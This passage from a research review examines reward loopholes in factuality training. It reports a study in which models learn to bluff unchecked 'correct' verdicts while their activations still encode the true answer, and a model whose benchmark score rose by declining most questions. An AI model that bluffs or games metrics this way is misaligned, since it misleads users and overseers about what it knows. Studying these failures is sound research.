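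A more general limit of the comparison is how little training it used. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and adjusted only a small set of added weights. FLAME's improvement in factual accuracy did reappear in its original setup, and FactAlign's reappeared when the team tested the published model. The results are good evidence that these rewards have loopholes, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work.

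Fact-checking rewards also depend on what the checker finds, so a true claim counts the same as a false one if the search returns no support for it. When the team checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length. Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to prefer claims that are easy to confirm, which is close to preferring true claims but discourages true ones that are hard to confirm.

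### When a bluff pays more than an honest attempt

Even a perfect checker can train a policy to make false claims if some answers earn a reward without a check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race* with a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward b without a check.

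On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r if the checker accepts the input and nothing otherwise. If attempts succeed with probability p, honesty pays better on average when

p × r / b > 1

One of the models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts before training. With the rewards for a successful attempt and a bluff both set to 1, an honest attempt earned 0.735 on average and a bluff earned 1. The reward for a successful attempt would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff for honest attempts to earn as much as bluffing.

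This rule predicted the results well. In seven setups involving code, logic puzzles and grade-school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while most runs well below 1 did. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at honest attempts before it stopped making them. In one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that at the start rewarded honest verdicts as much as the checker had, but didn't depend on whether the attempt worked. All four of those runs collapsed into bluffing.

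Rewarding honesty more heavily doesn't always improve results. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because they had learned to label programs "buggy" too readily.

The model could bluff even when it still had the relevant information. On one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the network's activations before training. After the model's honesty had fallen sharply, the classifier could still read the right verdict from the activations.

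The researchers deliberately rewarded unchecked verdicts to study the effect. On the logic tasks, the model stayed at least 90% honest when they rewarded only answers with a valid proof. But a policy can always collect a reward for "I don't know", just as it can for an unchecked verdict. KnowRL, for example, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering earns more than declining on average only if the policy is right more than two-thirds of the time.

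Declining to answer hard questions is then the best choice and also an honest one, but it can make a policy look more knowledgeable than it is. Amatya and colleagues found that the published KnowRL model declined most SimpleQA questions, and that its score rose because the metric leaves out refusals.

### What a successful correction shows

If deleting a direction changes which answers win, that direction must have affected the scores. But what decides the scores afterwards depends on the reward model, as Fein and colleagues' length correction shows. They deleted a direction that separates long correct solutions to arithmetic problems from short correct ones, then compared both kinds with wrong solutions again.

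| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one, before and after | Long correct solution beats wrong one, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |

The correction greatly reduced the effect of length in all three models. DeBERTa no longer does better than guessing, which confirms that it had mostly been picking the longer text. The other two models still pick the correct solution most of the time, so their scores must also depend on something correlated with correctness.

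Whatever the score tracks beyond surface features could be correctness, the coherence of the solution, or what well-informed raters would believe. Comparing long answers with short ones, or hedged answers with plain ones, can't separate these possibilities. For example, a rater's mistaken belief that Sydney is Australia's capital isn't a surface feature, and it doesn't change with the wording of the answer.

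Researchers could look for a direction that represents such beliefs by comparing popular misconceptions with less familiar truths on one set of questions. They could then delete that direction and test the reward model on other questions that raters also tend to get wrong. If the true answers then scored higher than the popular ones, the remaining score would be tracking correctness even on questions where raters are usually mistaken.
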